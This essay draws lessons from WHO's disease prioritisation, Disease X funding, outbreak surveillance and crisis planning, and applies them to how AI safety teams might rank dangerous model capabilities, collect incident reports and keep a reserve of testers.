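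A disease could also be missing from the list because it was outside the Blueprint's scope. WHO left out influenza, tuberculosis and HIV, for example, because they already had their own programmes. Pulik et al. (2026) reviewed priority lists from many organisations and found rabies and influenza A named most often. They could not merge the lists into one meaningful ranking, partly because the lists' scopes differed so much.

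### How weights change a ranking

Suppose a safety team scores two capabilities from 1 to 5 for severity, nearness (how soon models are likely to have the ability) and measurability. The scores here are invented:

| Capability | Severity | Nearness | Measurability | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
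| Biological design | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The first set of weights puts persuasion ahead and the second puts biological design ahead, although the team hasn't changed its mind about either capability. With these scores, biological design ranks higher whenever severity has more weight than nearness. The weight on measurability has no direct effect on the order because both capabilities score 2 on it.

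WHO had the same problem. Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases*, report that the lack of vaccines, drugs and tests was a heavily weighted criterion in 2017, yet removing it or doubling its weight hardly changed the ranking. Almost every candidate disease lacked them, so WHO moved the criterion to the screening stage. A safety team whose candidate capabilities are all severe would likewise learn little by scoring severity.

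Organisations choose different weights. WHO gave severity a weight of about 16%, while an Indian exercise described in *Strengthening India's pandemic preparedness with the four zonal institutes of virology* gave it 22%. Organisations also choose how to combine the scores. *Prioritisation and risk ranking of epidemic-prone diseases for emergency preparedness and response* describes an exercise in Eastern Africa that multiplied the average score for epidemic potential by the average for severity. If our team multiplied severity by nearness, persuasion would rank first, by 12 to 10, even though no one had chosen a weight.

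A published ranking therefore reflects its authors' priorities as well as the dangers, and readers can separate the two only if they have the scores and the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reached different conclusions about persuasion but published neither scores nor weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disagreement was about evidence.

WHO checked how much its ranking depended on the weights. Si Mehand and colleagues tried the weighting from a similar exercise in Kenya, removed criteria one at a time, and doubled the weights of others. The diseases fell into the same three tiers every time. With the Kenyan weights, only Lassa fever and Rift Valley fever swapped places. The leading diseases apparently scored high on most criteria, unlike the two capabilities in our example, one of which is more severe and the other nearer.

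A ranking can stay the same however the weights are changed and still be wrong, because changing the weights doesn't correct the experts' scores. During the 2017 review, participants noticed that the diseases with the most support had all recently caused major outbreaks. Si Mehand and colleagues call this recall bias, and suggest reviewing the evidence on every candidate each year, whether or not it has been in the news. AI safety teams are probably prone to it too. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, any panel would be likely to give hacking a high score.

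### From single diseases to families

Candidates can also drop out before anyone scores them. In 2018, the committee did not score mpox, then called monkeypox, because too few experts had proposed it, although the committee discussed the disease and stressed its risk. Mpox caused international emergencies in 2022 and 2024.

WHO's 2017 list had one entry for MERS and another for "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases" such as SARS. In 2018 the committee tried to name specific diseases instead of families, so it put MERS and SARS in a single entry and moved the other dangerous coronaviruses to the group that needed monitoring and research. Less than two years later, one of those other coronaviruses caused COVID-19, which WHO added to the list in early 2020 (WHO, 2022). The narrower wording had removed the entry that would have covered COVID-19, though this may have done little harm,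 since research on MERS helped against the new virus.

WHO reversed its earlier approach in *Pathogens prioritization* (2024). More than 200 scientists examined 1,652 pathogens in 28 viral families and one group of bacteria. They rated each pathogen's risk from 1 to 5 or said they had too little data. The last option is valuable because a panel forced to give a number might rate a little-studied pathogen low, and readers would then mistake a lack of data for low risk.

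WHO now recommends three levels of work. Priority pathogens, the known threats, get their own vaccines and treatments. Researchers study prototype pathogens, each a representative member of a family, in the hope that the results will carry over to the family's other members. All families get some basic research, even those the experts consider low risk. WHO compares the older approach to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

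There is good evidence that work on one virus can help with its relatives. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* gives the example of Zika, where earlier work on yellow fever, dengue and other viruses in the same family sped up emergency vaccine development. But the new approach gives a funder with a small budget less help in deciding where to start, because the 2024 list names more than 30 priority pathogens, while the 2018 list had eight entries.

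A safety team could group capabilities that seem to depend on the same skill. Long programming tasks might serve as a prototype for hacking, self-replication and automated research, so the team would retest all three after a jump in programming. This would have been useful with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking improved along with its programming. However, biologists can use genes to confirm that viruses in a family share an ancestry. AI researchers have no equivalent, so they would have to keep checking whether the abilities in a group improve together.

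### What Disease X paid for

WHO used the name Disease X for a threat not yet identified, either a pathogen not known to cause human disease or a known one that had become more contagious or more severe. WHO included this entry to encourage research that would be useful whatever caused the next epidemic.

Listing a disease as a priority does little unless somebody funds the work on it. Much of the money came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and charities launched in 2017 to fund vaccines. By October 2019, CEPI had committed up to $54 million to three projects for Disease X, about 12% of its $456 million total (CEPI, 2019). All three were vaccine platforms, which keep the same basic components and swap in genetic or protein material from a new pathogen. The recipients were the German company CureVac, Imperial College London and the University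 of Queensland. Since they could not test a vaccine against an unknown disease, CEPI wanted each recipient to show that its platform worked in the laboratory or in animals against three known pathogens, and in people against two of them.

COVID-19 soon tested this preparation. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and CEPI launched its first three vaccine programmes on 23 January, when the world had 581 confirmed cases. According to CEPI's *2.0 Programme Document* (2021), the first emergency authorisation by a stringent regulator came 326 days after the sequence was published. Vaccine development had typically taken about ten years.

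Yet none of the three Disease X platforms produced a licensed COVID-19 vaccine. Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests, as Times Higher Education's *University of Queensland abandons coronavirus vaccine* (2020) reports. CureVac's first vaccine was only about 48% effective in a large trial, and the company withdrew it in 2021. Imperial decided not to take its vaccine into large trials.

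Work on a named disease helped more. CEPI had put over $140 million into vaccines for MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus related to the one behind COVID-19. Mooney writes in *Preparing for the next "Disease X"* that most of CEPI's MERS partners switched to the new virus within weeks. They included the University of Oxford, whose vaccine AstraZeneca later made. But the Oxford team had also been preparing for an unknown disease. In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, Sarah Gilbert, one of the team's leaders, describes planning how to respond faster than ever before. "And then Disease X arrived," she says. So it is hard to say how much of Oxford's speed came from knowing about coronaviruses and how much from having a general method ready.

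Three failures are also too few to show that the reserve was a bad investment. If each platform had a one in five chance of success, all three would fail about half the time. CEPI was lucky that the new virus belonged to a family it had already paid people to study. If it had come from a neglected family, the MERS money would have helped much less and general platforms would have mattered more. CEPI now wants prototype vaccines for a range of viral families and aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days.

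WHO has since changed what the placeholder means. Its 2024 working definition of "Pathogen X" is a pathogen that is not an international threat now but could become one through plausible changes in its biology or spread. This gives researchers something specific to work on, but a category meant for unknown threats could become another list of suspected ones. WHO's recommendation to study every pathogen family reduces that risk to some extent.

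### Collecting rumours of an outbreak

Someone still has to notice that an outbreak has begun. In routine surveillance, clinics and laboratories report the number of cases of specified diseases, so the reports have no category for a new disease. Event-based surveillance collects less structured information, such as news stories, social media posts, rumours and calls from doctors who have seen something unusual.

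Event-based surveillance gave early notice of COVID-19. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, a service through which specialists share reports of outbreaks, asked for information about unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The next day, WHO's office in China found a notice about the cases on the city health commission's website. In late December, the Queensland vaccine team, which had a grant to prepare for Disease X, also noticed tweets about a new respiratory infection. Young (2020) recalls in *Disease X ver1.0* that the team at first treated the outbreak as an exercise to test its platform and did not expect it to spread around the world.

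In 2018, WHO was picking up about 7,000 signals a month. Some 300 of these needed follow-up, 30 needed an investigation and only ten, or one in 700, led to a full risk assessment. The others were not all false alarms, since many would have been duplicates or small outbreaks that local officials could handle.

WHO can handle 7,000 signals a month because the first check is quick. At two minutes each, sorting them would take about 233 hours. At 40 hours each, investigating all of them would take 280,000 hours, while investigating 30 would take 1,200. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) explain that one odd data point is rarely enough to raise an alarm, so analysts look for further evidence, which may also be ambiguous. They think AI tools can help find anomalies but want people to review the results before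 anyone acts on them.

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, set out what happens next. A country has 48 hours to assess a report of a possible emergency, using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

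If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. Countries must report even a single case of a few diseases, such as smallpox. WHO can also ask a country to verify an unofficial report, and the country then has 24 hours to give a first reply. The head of WHO decides whether to declare an international emergency after hearing from a committee of experts.

These rules worked less well than the detection. WHO asked China about the Wuhan cases on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. The expert committee was divided when it first met on 22 and 23 January, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, a month after the first notice. Countries also have a reason to report late, because an announcement can reduce their tourism and trade.

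### User reports, incident databases and reserve testers for AI

Some AI laws now contain a version of this reporting. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that such duties assume someone receiving the reports can trace the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage.

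California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. A user who discovers that a chatbot can identify the street in a stranger's holiday photo hasn't witnessed such an incident. The developer is the natural recipient for reports of new abilities like this one, and users have already helped by publicising o3's skill with photos and complaining about GPT-4o's flattery.

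Developers could make these reports more useful by adapting WHO's rule. They might ask whether the ability could seriously hurt someone, whether it is much stronger than the last test showed, whether other people can reproduce it, and whether existing safeguards miss it. A report with two yeses would go to a tester within a day. Developers have a big advantage over health officials because they can often check a report by running the same prompt again, which may take a few minutes. Checking is harder when the report concerns an agent that worked for hours on a system that has since changed.

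A criminal who finds a useful ability will not report it, so developers need to look for misuse themselves as well as collect user reports. Like countries with a disease outbreak, developers also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find, because a published report can attract regulators and worry customers.

Incident databases collect cases from many companies. The AI Incident Database has gathered reports since 2020, and the OECD has run a monitor since 2023 that finds incidents by scanning the news. The monitor is the closer of the two to event-based surveillance. But news reports usually appear after something has gone wrong, so a database of them is better at showing which harms are spreading than at revealing a new ability early. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases sort failures by cause and harm, not by what would fix them.

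A reserve of testers with no assigned subject would be the equivalent of Disease X funding. OpenAI's former programme for finding unknown dangers was similar. The UK's AI Security Institute had to move staff from other work after its testing incident in July 2026, and a reserve could reduce that kind of disruption.

Suppose the team in the earlier example, which has 900 hours of expert time before a release, set aside 12% for surprises, the share that CEPI gave its Disease X platforms. It would have 108 hours, enough for 36 quick checks of three hours each, or nearly seven participants in a trial like Anthropic's virus study. The team's main tests would become slightly less precise, but it could look into almost any surprise within days.

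The reserve would need some protection from managers, who will be tempted to reassign idle testers whenever a release is late. The Queensland team had a three-year grant, so it could keep working on its platform when there was no emergency. AI testers could have similar fixed terms. Between surprises, they could practise by trying their general tools on abilities that other teams have already measured, which would be like CEPI's requirement to try each platform on known pathogens. This would show whether the reserve worked well before the team had to rely on it.

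### Planning without a forecast

A country can rank a threat correctly and still prepare for the wrong version of it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of the United Kingdom, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The plans did not account for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. WHO's experts had considered a similar possibility, since the factors in *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* include whether people often become infectious before they have symptoms.

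Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method called decision making under deep uncertainty, which planners use when they can't agree on how likely different futures are. The planners look for measures that would help in many futures, rather than preparing for the most likely one, and for cheap protection against the worst. The researchers use "capability" to mean something a government can do in a crisis, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power. They rank governments' responses and do not say which AI abilities to test.

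They began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. To get a varied set of scenarios, they chose three yes-or-no features for each kind, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. They then rated government capabilities against the scenarios, judging whether each capability would be relevant, whether a government could use it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it might do.

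The ranking depends on what a government wants. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under a rule that favours measures likely to help without backfiring, and under most of the other rules. Such coordination is useful almost everywhere, but it rarely ends a crisis by itself. When the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest figure.

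These results are only a demonstration. The team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of experts. A full version would require thousands of judgements. The researchers say the ranking is tentative, and they admit that leaving out probabilities does not make the method neutral, because the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. They cite an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat.

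A safety team could still use the approach to plan its reserve. It could describe a varied set of possible surprises, including some it thinks unlikely, and list the staff, tools and powers each would require. If nearly all of them required someone with the authority to pause a training run, the team could give someone that authority now, without first agreeing on which surprise was most likely.
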